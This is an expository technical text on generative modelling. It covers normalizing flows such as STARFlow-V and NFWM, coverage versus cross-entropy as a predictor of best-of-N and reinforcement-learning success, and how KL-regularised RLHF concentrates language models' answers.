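Normalizing flows give an exact likelihood instead of a bound. A flow is an invertible function f that turns data x into noise z with a known density p₀. A program generates data by drawing noise and applying the inverse of f.

In one dimension, consider a short interval of width dx around x. The function maps it to an interval of width |f′(x)| dx around f(x). Both intervals must have the same probability, because x falls in the first exactly when z falls in the second:

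```
q(x) · dx   =   p₀( f(x) ) · |f′(x)| · dx

log q(x)    =   log p₀( f(x) )  +  log |f′(x)|
```

Suppose the two recorded values are 3 and 5, the function is f(x) = (x − 4)/σ, and the noise is standard Gaussian. The derivative of f is 1/σ, so the second term adds ln σ to the loss.

| σ | Values after the function | Average of −log p₀ | ln σ | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 and 2 | 2.919 | −0.693 | 2.226 |
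| 1 | −1 and 1 | 1.419 | 0 | 1.419 |
| 2 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.044 | 0.693 | 1.737 |

Without the derivative term, training would keep increasing σ, because a larger σ moves every value closer to zero, where the noise density is highest. The derivative term penalises this shrinkage, so the loss is lowest at σ = 1.

This linear function still gives a single Gaussian with its peak at 4, between the two values. A nonlinear function can give two peaks. Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, and f rises by 0.49 as x goes from 0 to 1, by 0.02 from 1 to 3, and by 0.49 from 3 to 4. The model then puts 49% of its probability on each outer interval and 2% on the gap. It can't give the gap zero probability, because a continuous invertible function can't be constant over an interval.

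With many dimensions, the Jacobian determinant replaces the derivative. It measures how f changes volumes and generally takes a lot of computation, so designers choose functions that make it simple. According to *FARMER* (2025), requiring f to be invertible also limits what a flow can express. The paper traces the recent revival of flows to autoregressive designs built from transformers, such as TARFlow for images.

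### STARFlow-V

STARFlow-V, a video generator from Apple with 7 billion parameters, uses this autoregressive design. Each of its blocks transforms a sequence u one value at a time:

```
zᵢ  =  [ uᵢ − µ(u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) ]  /  σ(u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)
```

A transformer computes µ and σ from the earlier values. Because later values cannot affect earlier outputs, the log-determinant is −Σ ln σ. As in WaveNet, training processes every position at once, but generation must produce one value at a time. Parallel WaveNet's student instead generates quickly but computes likelihoods slowly.

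STARFlow-V combines a large block, which goes through the whole video in order, with several small blocks that go back and forth within each frame. One block alone would make every value Gaussian given the earlier ones, but together the blocks can represent distributions with many peaks. Only the large block carries information between frames, and only forwards in time. Gu and colleagues argue that this limits how much errors accumulate, because the large block conditions on its own intermediate values instead of finished frames.

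A pretrained autoencoder from Wan2.2 first compresses every block of 16 by 16 pixels and four frames into 48 numbers, a 64-fold reduction. Gu and colleagues then add a little Gaussian noise to these latents, which stabilises training. The likelihood is exact only for the noisy latents, not for clean latents, pixels or video files.

The noise creates a further task, because the flow learns to generate slightly noisy latents. In principle, one can remove small noise by moving each sample along the gradient of its log-density:

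```
clean sample   ≈   noisy sample  +  (noise variance) · (gradient of log q)
```

Denoising with the flow's gradient left bright speckles and depended on future frames. Gu and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict this gradient using only one future frame. The second network's squared-error loss does not affect the flow's parameters, which are still trained by likelihood alone. But the finished video has passed through both the denoiser and the autoencoder's decoder, so the flow's likelihood does not describe its distribution.

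In a test on 1,000 videos with large motions, adding noise to the latents and removing it with this network reduced reconstruction accuracy from 32.2 to 26.7 decibels. Accuracy fell to 22.1 decibels when the flow's own gradient was used to remove the noise, and to 24.0 when the decoder was fine-tuned to remove it.

Gu and colleagues evaluated the model on VBench, which scores visual quality and agreement with the prompt.

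| Model | Method | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | Closed-source | 85.06 |
| SkyReel-v2 | Autoregressive diffusion | 83.90 |
| Wan2.1 | Diffusion | 83.69 |
| NOVA | Autoregressive diffusion | 80.12 |
| STARFlow-V | Normalizing flow | 79.70 |
| NOVA, one frame at a time | Autoregressive diffusion | 75.31 |
| Wan2.1, causal version | Autoregressive diffusion | 74.96 |

STARFlow-V's score used prompts expanded by a language model. With the original prompts, it scored 78.67. STARFlow-V trails the best diffusion models but beats the two diffusion baselines in the bottom rows, which also generate frame by frame. Those baselines are not strong. The causal version of Wan2.1 has only 1.3 billion parameters and is a checkpoint that other researchers use as the starting point for Self-Forcing, which trains a model on its own generated frames. The frame-by-frame scores do not include Self-Forcing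 itself.

The evidence on long videos comes from examples. STARFlow-V was trained on five-second clips, but its 30-second videos stayed sharp and stable, while those from NOVA and Self-Forcing blurred or drifted in colour.

A 3-billion-parameter version took over 30 minutes to generate a five-second clip one value at a time. A parallel method cut this time about 15-fold by guessing a whole block of values, then repeatedly recomputing them all from the previous guess until they barely change. Generation is still far from real time. Gu and colleagues also report physically impossible events, such as an octopus passing through the wall of a jar, and found no clean scaling law with their current data. Video flows trained by exact likelihood have therefore not yet shown the predictable improvement that Henighan and colleagues measured for codes.

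### Predicting the results of actions

Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, use a flow to predict how a scene changes when an agent acts. Their model, NFWM, converts each frame into latents with an invertible encoder. A transformer then reads the past latents and the chosen action, and outputs a Gaussian mean and width for every latent value of the next frame. The training loss is the negative of

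```
log q(next frame | past, action)   =   log p(next latents | past, action)  +  log |det J|
```

where J is the encoder's Jacobian matrix at the next frame. Unlike STARFlow-V, the model assigns a likelihood to pixels, though again with a little Gaussian noise added. The encoder and predictor learn together. If the loss were only the squared error between predicted and actual latents, the encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every frame the same latents. Invertibility rules this out.

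Li and colleagues trained NFWM on the game Flappy Bird by likelihood alone, then froze it and fitted small networks to estimate reward and collisions from its internal states. Before each move, a planner compared imagined sequences of 40 actions. The planner passed 100 pipes, the maximum in the test, in all ten games. Comparison models trained to predict latents with squared error never passed more than two pipes, but each was trained only once and without tuning.

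The Teleport task tests how a model handles several possible futures. An agent that enters a doorway lands at one of two places with equal probability. NFWM's samples show both outcomes, while LeWM and SMWM, which make a single prediction, initially place the agent between the two places. NFWM's predictor uses a Gaussian with only one peak, but the curved inverse of the encoder can turn it into two groups of images, as in the one-dimensional example.

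Better predictions of the two futures helped planning only modestly. NFWM reached the goal in 37.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for SMWM and 11.3% for LeWM. Its lead over SMWM is within the variation between training runs. A version that generates each frame in parts, where later parts can depend on earlier ones, reached the goal in 25 of 50 cases in one run, but planning took 22 times as long.

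Likelihood also did not produce latents suited to every use. In Teleport and several other tasks, the planner measures the distance between predicted latents and those of a goal image. Rescaling the latents changes these distances but loses no information about the frame. Li and colleagues therefore add a loss that trains the latents so that the action between two frames can be inferred from them. On Push-T, a task of pushing an object into position, removing this loss reduced success from 86% to 34%, with one training run for each version.

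NFWM's strongest result against other stochastic models comes from a version of Atari Boxing with a partly random opponent. Policies trained on NFWM's imagined games scored 77.4 on average, compared with 64.5 for DreamerV3, an established world model limited here to a memory of three frames. But keeping every detail of the frame slows planning. On Push-T, NFWM needed 10 seconds for each planning decision, while LeWM, which uses compact latents, needed 0.3 seconds. All the tests were in simulated environments.

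## From pretraining to later training: coverage of good answers

Reward-based training can act only on answers that a language model produces, so the base model must make good answers probable enough to appear in a practical number of samples. The base model's cross-entropy loss does not reliably indicate whether it does. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which a better next-token predictor did not become a better model after further training, and explains the mismatch with a quantity called the coverage profile.

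### Best-of-N sampling and the coverage profile

Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to use a reward without further training. A program draws N answers to a question from the model, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. If every answer is either right or wrong, the method succeeds when at least one of the N is right. A model that answers correctly with probability s succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. At s = 0.01, that is 1% for one sample and 63% for 100. The average of this probability over a set of questions is called pass@N, or pass@k for k samples.

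The coverage profile measures how much of the data a model makes too rare to find in this way. Let p be the data distribution and q the model's, and draw a question x and its answer y from the data. Then

```
Cov_N(data || model)   =   probability that   p(y|x) / q(y|x)  ≥  N
```

Lower values are better. A value of 0.05 at N = 100 means 5% of answers in the data are at least 100 times less probable under the model than under the data distribution.

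Chen and colleagues show that good coverage is enough for best-of-N to work. For any source of good answers, let Cov_M be the model's coverage profile at level M with respect to that source. If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M·ln(1/ε) samples bring the success rate to within Cov_M + ε of the source's own. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 920 samples.

Conversely, poor coverage makes best-of-N fail on some task. Suppose a task rewards exactly the answers that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under the source, and the source gives such answers 30% of the time. The model then gives them at most 0.3/(2N) of the time, so the probability that N samples include at least one is at most 15%. This is a worst case, and the same model may do well on a task that rewards other answers.

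### The mean and the tail

The forward KL is the mean, over answers in the data, of the log density ratio ln [p(y|x)/q(y|x)]. The coverage profile is the probability that this ratio is at least ln N. The two measures can rank models differently, as they do for four models of the clerk's coin records.

| Model | Forward KL (nats) | Coverage profile, N = 2 | Coverage profile, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
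| A: 40% "heads", 40% "tails", 20% misprints | 0.217 | 0 | 0 |
| B: nearly always "heads" | 2.758 | 0.4995 | 0 |
| Always "heads" | ∞ | 0.5005 | 0.5005 |
| Half "heads", half "tails", no misprints | ∞ | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Model B produces "tails" about 500 times too rarely, but drawing a thousand samples can make up for this. The last two models both have infinite KL divergence, although one gives zero probability to half of the data and the other to only a thousandth of it.

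A low KL still limits the tail. Both distributions sum to 1, so adding q − p to every term leaves the total unchanged:

```
KL   =   Σ [ p ln(p/q) − p + q ]
```

No term in this sum is negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1. Where p/q is at least N, the term is at least p·(ln N − 1). Keeping only those terms gives

```
Cov_N   ≤   KL / ( ln N − 1 )          for N > e
```

With a KL of 10 nats, guaranteeing a value of 0.5 requires ln N − 1 = 20, so N = e²¹, or about 1.3 billion samples. Guaranteeing 0.1 requires N = e¹⁰¹, or about 7 × 10⁴³ samples.

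Ten nats over a 1,000-token answer is only 0.01 nats per token. At the same rate, a 10,000-token answer has a total of 100 nats, and getting a bound of even 0.5 then requires e²⁰¹ samples, which makes the bound useless. Better training cannot always prevent the KL from growing with length. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter family of next-token models. For any rule that selects a model from the family, some data distribution in the family leaves a KL of at least H/(4n) with a probability of at least 25%, where H is the length of a text and n is the number of training texts.

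The bound also cannot be tightened much, because some pairs of distributions nearly reach it. Something else must therefore explain why best-of-N works on long answers.

### Why coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy

Suppose the clerk's book has 1,000 entries. There is a 37% chance that it contains no misprint. The maximum-likelihood model then gives "haeds" zero probability and has an infinite KL, but it fails to cover only 0.1% of future entries. A more common outcome, with a probability of 1%, would be missing from only about one in 23,000 such books. Any outcome missing from the sample is therefore probably rare, and the coverage profile is small at every N from 2 upwards.

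The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* extends this to sequence models. It assumes that the set of available models contains the data distribution. For N of at least 8, the maximum-likelihood model then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

```
Cov_N   ≲   (1 / ln N) · (fine complexity) / n    +    [ coarse complexity + ln(1/δ) ] / n
```

Each complexity is the logarithm of the number of models that differ noticeably. The fine one treats two models as different if their log-probabilities for some text differ even slightly, and the coarse one only if they differ by more than a fixed fraction of ln N. (The fine term also contains a small allowance for rounding.)

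Comparable guarantees for KL contain an extra factor, the largest possible log density ratio, which can grow in proportion to the text's length. The coverage bound does not have this factor. Guarantees in Hellinger distance, such as the one from Rohatgi and colleagues for whole texts, also avoid it, but the coverage bound they imply does not improve as N grows.

For example, suppose there are a million candidate models and 100,000 training texts, and one candidate gives 1% of the data probabilities at least 1,000 times too low. About 1,000 of the training texts fall in that 1%. For each of them, the candidate's log-likelihood is at least ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, below that of the true distribution, which adds up to about 6,900 nats.

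The candidate could recover some of this by giving the other texts more probability than the true distribution does. But the texts are samples from the true distribution, so with 99% confidence, no candidate of this kind gains more than about 1,020 nats. Even with that gain, the candidate would be about 5,900 nats behind the true distribution, which is also on the list, so it cannot be the maximum-likelihood choice.

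A larger N increases the penalty for each missed text, so the first term of the theorem shrinks as ln N grows. The second term allows for candidates that miss so little of the data that none of the missed texts appear in the training set, as with the absent misprint. Misses count equally regardless of severity. At N = 1,000, a text that is 10⁶ times too rare and one that is 10⁶⁰⁰ times too rare each count as one miss, although they contribute 14 and 1,382 nats to the average that makes up the KL.

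Length can still have an effect through the complexity terms. Chen and colleagues show that this effect is only logarithmic for simple linear next-token models with few parameters. With many parameters, the effect depends on how much of the text is hard to predict, so a long text behaves like a short one if the context nearly determines most of its tokens.

The theorem describes the exact maximum of the likelihood, which real training only approaches. For linear models, Chen and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent can have a coverage profile that grows in proportion to text length. Some prompts produce very large gradients on long texts, which force the optimiser to take small steps and so learn slowly from the other prompts. Normalising each batch's gradient by its magnitude removes the dependence on length. Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, does something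 similar for each parameter separately, but it is only a conjecture that this brings the same benefit.

### Lower loss, worse coverage

Chen and colleagues compared the two quantities in practice on an artificial task whose data distribution they set themselves. A small transformer reads the connections of a layered graph and writes a path from start to target. Each graph has four valid paths, but the data contain only one of them. One rule determines that path in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule does in the other 10%. Which rule applies can be calculated from the graph, but the calculation is too hard for the model to learn.

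The model first trained on an equal mixture of graphs that followed the first rule, the second rule or a random choice of path. During fine-tuning on the 90–10 mixture, its KL fell steadily, while its coverage first improved and then worsened. For a simplified calculation of how this can happen, suppose a model has learned both rules but cannot determine which one applies.

| Probability of following each rule | Forward KL (nats) | Coverage profile, N = 5 | pass@1 | pass@8 |
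|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.325 | 0.1 | 82% | 95.7% |

The second model has the lower loss and the better first answer, but the first model succeeds more often when each gets eight attempts. Overfitting cannot explain the experiment's result, because every fine-tuning batch contained new graphs. The result also does not contradict the theorem, because the model could not learn the data distribution. Across the saved checkpoints, KL and coverage predicted best-of-N success about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large.

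A second experiment varied the path length, using 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 5% of the graphs, half of the layers offered a choice between two nodes, and the model could not learn the rule for choosing. The final KL grew linearly with length, but the coverage profile did not change. If the model picks between the two nodes at random, these graphs add 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 nats to the average KL at the three lengths, but they add 0.05 to the coverage profile at N = 10 for all three.

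### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, but in the first graph experiment that checkpoint was a poor choice for best-of-N. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament instead. It compares each checkpoint with every other one and measures the share of held-out texts to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is the largest of these shares, and the tournament selects the checkpoint with the lowest score.

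In 10% of the graphs in the simplified example, the 50–50 model assigns the correct path five times as much probability as the 90–10 model does. This ratio is above N = 3, so the 90–10 model scores 0.1. In the other graphs, the 90–10 model assigns the correct path only 1.8 times as much probability, which is below N, so the 50–50 model scores 0 and is selected. Selecting for the lowest cross-entropy would have picked the 90–10 model.

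The method needs only the probabilities that the checkpoints give to real text, not rewards or samples. Rival models can stand in for the unknown data distribution because none of them can greatly overstate the probability of real text very often. On average, at most 1/N of real texts get at least N times their true probability from any given model. If a rival gives many real texts a much higher probability than the checkpoint does, the checkpoint's probabilities for those texts are probably too low.

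The guarantee is looser than one might expect from the selection rule. With N = 10,000, for example, one version guarantees that the winner's coverage profile at a million is at most a constant times the sum of the best candidate's profile at 100, 0.01, and a term for sampling error. The bound holds even if the data distribution is not among the candidates. In the graph experiment, the tournament found checkpoints with higher best-of-N success than the checkpoint with the lowest KL.

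### Assumptions behind the theory

The main theorem applies only if the set of available models includes the distribution of real text. Otherwise, the coverage bound may grow with the KL divergence between that distribution and the closest available model. Chen and colleagues prove better results for some sets of models, but not for neural networks in general.

Like KL, the coverage profile depends on the unknown probability p(y|x), so nobody can measure it on real text. It is measurable for a student model trained on a teacher's output, since the teacher's probabilities are available.

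Good coverage of the data also helps only if the data contain good answers. If 10% of the answers in the data are correct, the shortfall on the task is guaranteed to be at most ten times the coverage profile measured at N/10. If one in a thousand is correct, the factor is a thousand.

The measure is too strict in another respect, because it treats every wording of an answer as a separate item. A model that solves problems in its own way can therefore have poor coverage of the recorded solutions but still get the right results. Finally, the proofs concern best-of-N. Reinforcement learning updates the model as it samples, and what the model learns from easy questions can help with hard ones. Chen and colleagues therefore leave open what reinforcement learning requires at a minimum.

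### Tests on language models

Researchers who work with real models measure pass@k instead, which requires only questions with checkable answers. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) changed supervised fine-tuning to improve pass@k. Their method records the loss on every training answer before fine-tuning begins. At each step, it skips the answers in the batch whose loss has fallen most, so that training concentrates on those the model still fits badly. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 base model on mathematics and code, and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning in 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. The change raised pass@16 in 15 of them and had mixed effects on pass@1.

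They then trained five matched pairs of models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that draws a group of answers to each question and learns from the differences in their rewards. If every answer in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that question. In all five pairs, the model with filtered fine-tuning had the higher pass@1 afterwards. Three of the pairs used MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

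| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning method | pass@1 before GRPO | pass@16 before GRPO | pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | Ordinary | 53.0% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| BigCode | Filtered | 51.4% | 78.8% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder | Ordinary | 55.4% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| Magicoder | Filtered | 54.6% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | Ordinary | 58.3% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | Filtered | 55.8% | 82.4% | 76.3% |

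In each pair, the model that started with worse first answers finished with better ones, so choosing the starting model by pass@1 would have been a mistake every time. This is good evidence for the practical advice but weaker evidence that coverage is the cause, because filtering also keeps a model closer to its state before fine-tuning, which could help in other ways. Four of the five researchers had also worked on *The Coverage Principle*, so the test is not independent.

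Scores straight after fine-tuning can be a misleading guide to results after reinforcement learning, so *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes held-out loss and pass@k at large k as predictors. When fine-tuning repeated the same data for more epochs, those scores kept improving while the held-out loss rose sharply. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started reinforcement learning from intermediate pretraining checkpoints and found that checkpoints with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterward.

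In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning directly increased coverage by raising the measured probability that Qwen3-8B would produce a target string from 0.00% to 42.8%. Training with a reward for that string then succeeded, but it failed when started from the original model.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to perform two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding 3 to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After GRPO, two of the models still solved none. When one of these, Qwen3-1.7B, was first trained on 100 worked examples of the combined task, its pass@64 rose to 18%, and GRPO then raised its pass@1 from 6% to 45%. Being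 able to perform each operation separately was therefore not enough for GRPO to improve these two models, because the reward required complete answers.

The third model, Gemma-3-1B, reached a pass@1 of 48% after an initial pass@k of zero on the test problems. Qu later found that, before GRPO began, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A pass@k of zero on test problems therefore does not prove that reward-based training will have no correct answers to reinforce. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates that a question with no success in 1,024 attempts may still have a success rate of up to 0.29%, at 95% confidence. Large-k scores can also overstate a model's ability when answers are easy to guess.

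The same pattern appears outside language. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained diffusion models on recorded demonstrations to control simulated robots. Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger k, and could then decline while pass@1 kept improving. Success became concentrated on starting positions that the robot already handled well. Earlier checkpoints with a similar pass@1 but a higher pass@k did better than later ones after several kinds of further training. Unlike in the graph experiment, overfitting played a part. The later checkpoints had a higher denoising loss on held-out demonstrations at low noise levels, although their training loss was lower at every noise level.

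Cross-entropy is nonetheless a good predictor in some comparisons. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that an exponential function of pretraining loss fitted pass@k after supervised fine-tuning well across 36 runs, and fitted it better at larger k. This may conflict less with the graph experiment than it appears to, because a lower loss across separately pretrained models may reflect a better fit to nearly everything, including rare good answers, whereas the loss within one fine-tuning run can fall because probability moves from rare answers to common ones. Pretraining loss may therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing a base model, and pass@k at large k a better guide for deciding when to stop fine-tuning.

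## Rewards from human preference and the loss of diversity

A likelihood model that has learned its corpus well reproduces the corpus's proportions. If nine in ten answers to a question in the corpus are careless, the model writes careless answers 90% of the time, but users want the careful ones. Developers therefore add a reward to make better answers more probable. This usually improves the answers but often makes them more alike, and many researchers blame the reverse KL divergence that the training minimises. The algebra supports only part of that explanation, and in one well-documented family of models the largest loss of diversity comes from a training step that uses likelihood.

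### From comparisons to a reward

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue maximum-likelihood training on a smaller set of chosen prompts and answers.

The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers, and people pick the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer y a score R(y). The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

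```
P(first preferred)  =  1 / ( 1 + exp( −[ R(first) − R(second) ] ) )
```

Developers fit the scores to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. If 51% of people prefer a suggestion of coffee to one of tea, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(51/49), or 0.04. If 70% prefer coffee, the gap is 0.85.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model q to maximise

```
average of R(y) over the model's answers   −   β · KL( q || q_ref )
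```

where q_ref is the reference model, usually the model from the fine-tuning step, and β sets the cost of moving away from it. Without the penalty, the best model would always suggest coffee, even though 49% of people prefer tea. The penalty also limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model.

### The optimum and the reverse KL

The objective has an exact solution. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescale:

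```
G(y)  =  q_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z          Z  =  Σ q_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β )
```

To see why G is the optimum, take logarithms, solve for R(y) and substitute the result into the objective:

```
objective  =  Σ q(y) · [ R(y) − β log( q(y)/q_ref(y) ) ]
           =  Σ q(y) · [ β log( G(y)/q(y) ) + β log Z ]
           =  β log Z  −  β · KL( q || G )
```

Since Z does not depend on q, the objective is highest when q equals G, and gradient ascent on the objective is gradient descent on the reverse KL divergence from the model to G. Parallel WaveNet's student also minimised a reverse KL divergence, but its target was a teacher trained to imitate recordings, whereas G depends on the reward.

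Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It writes the reward as β log(q/q_ref) plus a constant and fits q directly to people's choices between two answers. The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO is therefore also maximum-likelihood training, but it maximises the likelihood of the choices rather than the texts.

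### How concentrated the optimum is

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and propose other divergences as a neglected remedy for falling pass@k. Since a flexible model can approximate G under either direction of KL, GX-Chen and colleagues first check whether G itself is diverse. The odds between any two answers under G follow from its formula:

```
log [ G(y₁)/G(y₂) ]   =   log [ q_ref(y₁)/q_ref(y₂) ]   +   [ R(y₁) − R(y₂) ] / β
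```

Suppose two answers are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, G favors the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1. A model that matched G perfectly would give the other answer a probability below 10⁻⁴³ and would never produce it in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. This is mathematically correct, but those probabilities can be too small for the answers to appear in samples.

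Human preferences lead to similar odds. The table applies when the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often and the reward model is perfect.

| β | Odds of coffee if 51% prefer it | Odds of coffee if 70% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 55 to 1 | 6 × 10³⁶ to 1 |

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse and say that even a perfect reward model does not prevent it. At β = 1 the odds match people's preferences, but only because the reference model was neutral. If the reference model suggested coffee nine times as often as tea and people were evenly split, the optimum would keep those odds.

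Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for the model's entropy. The optimal model's probabilities are then proportional to exp(R), which matches the preferences whatever the reference model is. If applied to all strings, the method would give some probability to gibberish, so in practice they apply it only to responses that resemble natural language. The divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

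Fitting the reward can also reduce diversity. If everyone in the data preferred coffee to tea, the maximum-likelihood gap between their rewards would be infinite, and the model would never choose tea, whatever the value of β. In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues criticise RLHF and DPO for favouring deterministic solutions, and propose learning a target distribution from the comparisons instead.

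### Equal rewards

If two answers have the same reward, the last term in the odds formula is zero, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model for any β. Suppose the reference model gives two equally rewarded, acceptable answers probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and unacceptable answers the remaining 0.90. As β falls towards zero, the unacceptable answers lose their probability and G approaches 0.9 and 0.1 for the acceptable ones, so the odds between them are still 9 to 1.

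GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a failure of the objective, because a rare answer can be as good as a common one. But G loses none of the reference model's variety among acceptable answers. If one acceptable answer is a million times as likely as another under G, it was also a million times as likely before reward training.

Actual training can concentrate a model further than G. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended with a single answer, mostly "1", which the original model already favoured. Unless the original model's odds were extreme, these runs ended more concentrated than the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that models often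 produce only a few of many equally rewarded outcomes, and according to its title, the cause is the expected-reward objective itself.

The gradient may explain this. With a softmax, the gradient of the expected reward on an answer's score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. This is 0.081 and 0.009 for the answers with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01, so the common answer's score rises nine times as fast. If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, without a penalty, until 99% of answers are acceptable, the odds of the common answer over the rare one grow from 9 to 1 to about 240 to 1. A KL penalty would eventually bring the odds back to 9 to 1. But at β = 0.001 this correction is worth less than 0.0001 of reward, so training would probably stop long before then.

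### Different rewards and different starting odds

When one answer has the higher reward and the other the higher reference probability, β determines which one dominates. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while a rare one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. Their probabilities under G are equal when

```
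β   =   (1.0 − 0.75) / (−4.05 + 5.95)   =   0.132
```

| β | Favoured answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common | 5.2 to 1 |
| 0.15 | Common | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.132 | Neither | 1 to 1 |
| 0.10 | Rare | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.01 | Rare | 11 billion to 1 |

The odds in favour of the common answer never exceed the reference model's 6.7 to 1, however large β is, so the rare answer still appears. Only a small β makes one of the two nearly disappear. At β = 0.03, the rare answer is favoured by about 620 to 1. With thousands of possible answers, each pair balances at its own value of β, so no single value can balance them all.

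### Forward KL as a replacement

Developers can penalise KL(q_ref || q) instead. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then

```
G_fwd(y)   =   β · q_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )
```

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. With equal reference probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the odds are 200 to 1. This is far milder than e¹⁰⁰ to 1, so the direction of the penalty does matter. But the second answer still has a probability of only 0.5%.

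The new penalty does not turn training into forward-KL minimisation either. Training still averages the reward over the model's own samples, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, the gradient does not match the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target. In the 2026 conference version, they add that the choice of penalty changes both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises.

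Minimising the forward KL from G would require fine-tuning by maximum likelihood on samples from G, which nobody can draw directly. Some methods approximate this by sampling many answers from the model, keeping those with high rewards and fine-tuning on them. Even if the approximation were perfect, the model would match G and be just as concentrated. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with a more general family of divergences does not remove the bias they found.

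### Changing the reward instead

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target through the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for good answers and leaves rewards below it unchanged. Among the good answers in a batch, it selects the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z, and gives every good answer y the reward

```
new reward   =   R(z)  +  β · log [ q_ref(z) / q_ref(y) ]
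```

In the formula for G, q_ref(y) now cancels, so all good answers have the same probability under the optimum. With reference odds of 9 to 1 and β = 0.001, the rarer answer needs a bonus of only 0.0022. The program can give this bonus only to answers the model produces, so MARA still depends on the base model's coverage.

Many runs with MARA produced nearly equal proportions of 1s and 2s when the task was to produce either number. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended user requests and scored ten answers per prompt with a different reward model from the one used in training. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, another reinforcement-learning method.

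| Training | Reward on test prompts | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA had the highest rewards. It also gave the most distinct answers, but this lead is uncertain because the standard errors are about 0.25. It did not improve embedding diversity, which is the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings.

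In a drug-design task with 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 different molecules that scored above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for the established method REINVENT. When the task had a stricter synthesis requirement and a threshold of 0.85, MARA found 1,235 and REINVENT found 1,098. MARA did not consistently find a broader range of molecular structures, and in the first comparison it scored lower than REINVENT on one measure of that range (59 against 67).

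Giving all good answers equal probability is not always desirable. MARA treats every wording as a separate answer, so an idea that can be phrased in a thousand acceptable ways gets a thousand times the probability of an idea that can be phrased in only one. The bonus also offsets the KL penalty for any answer above the threshold, including one that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it.

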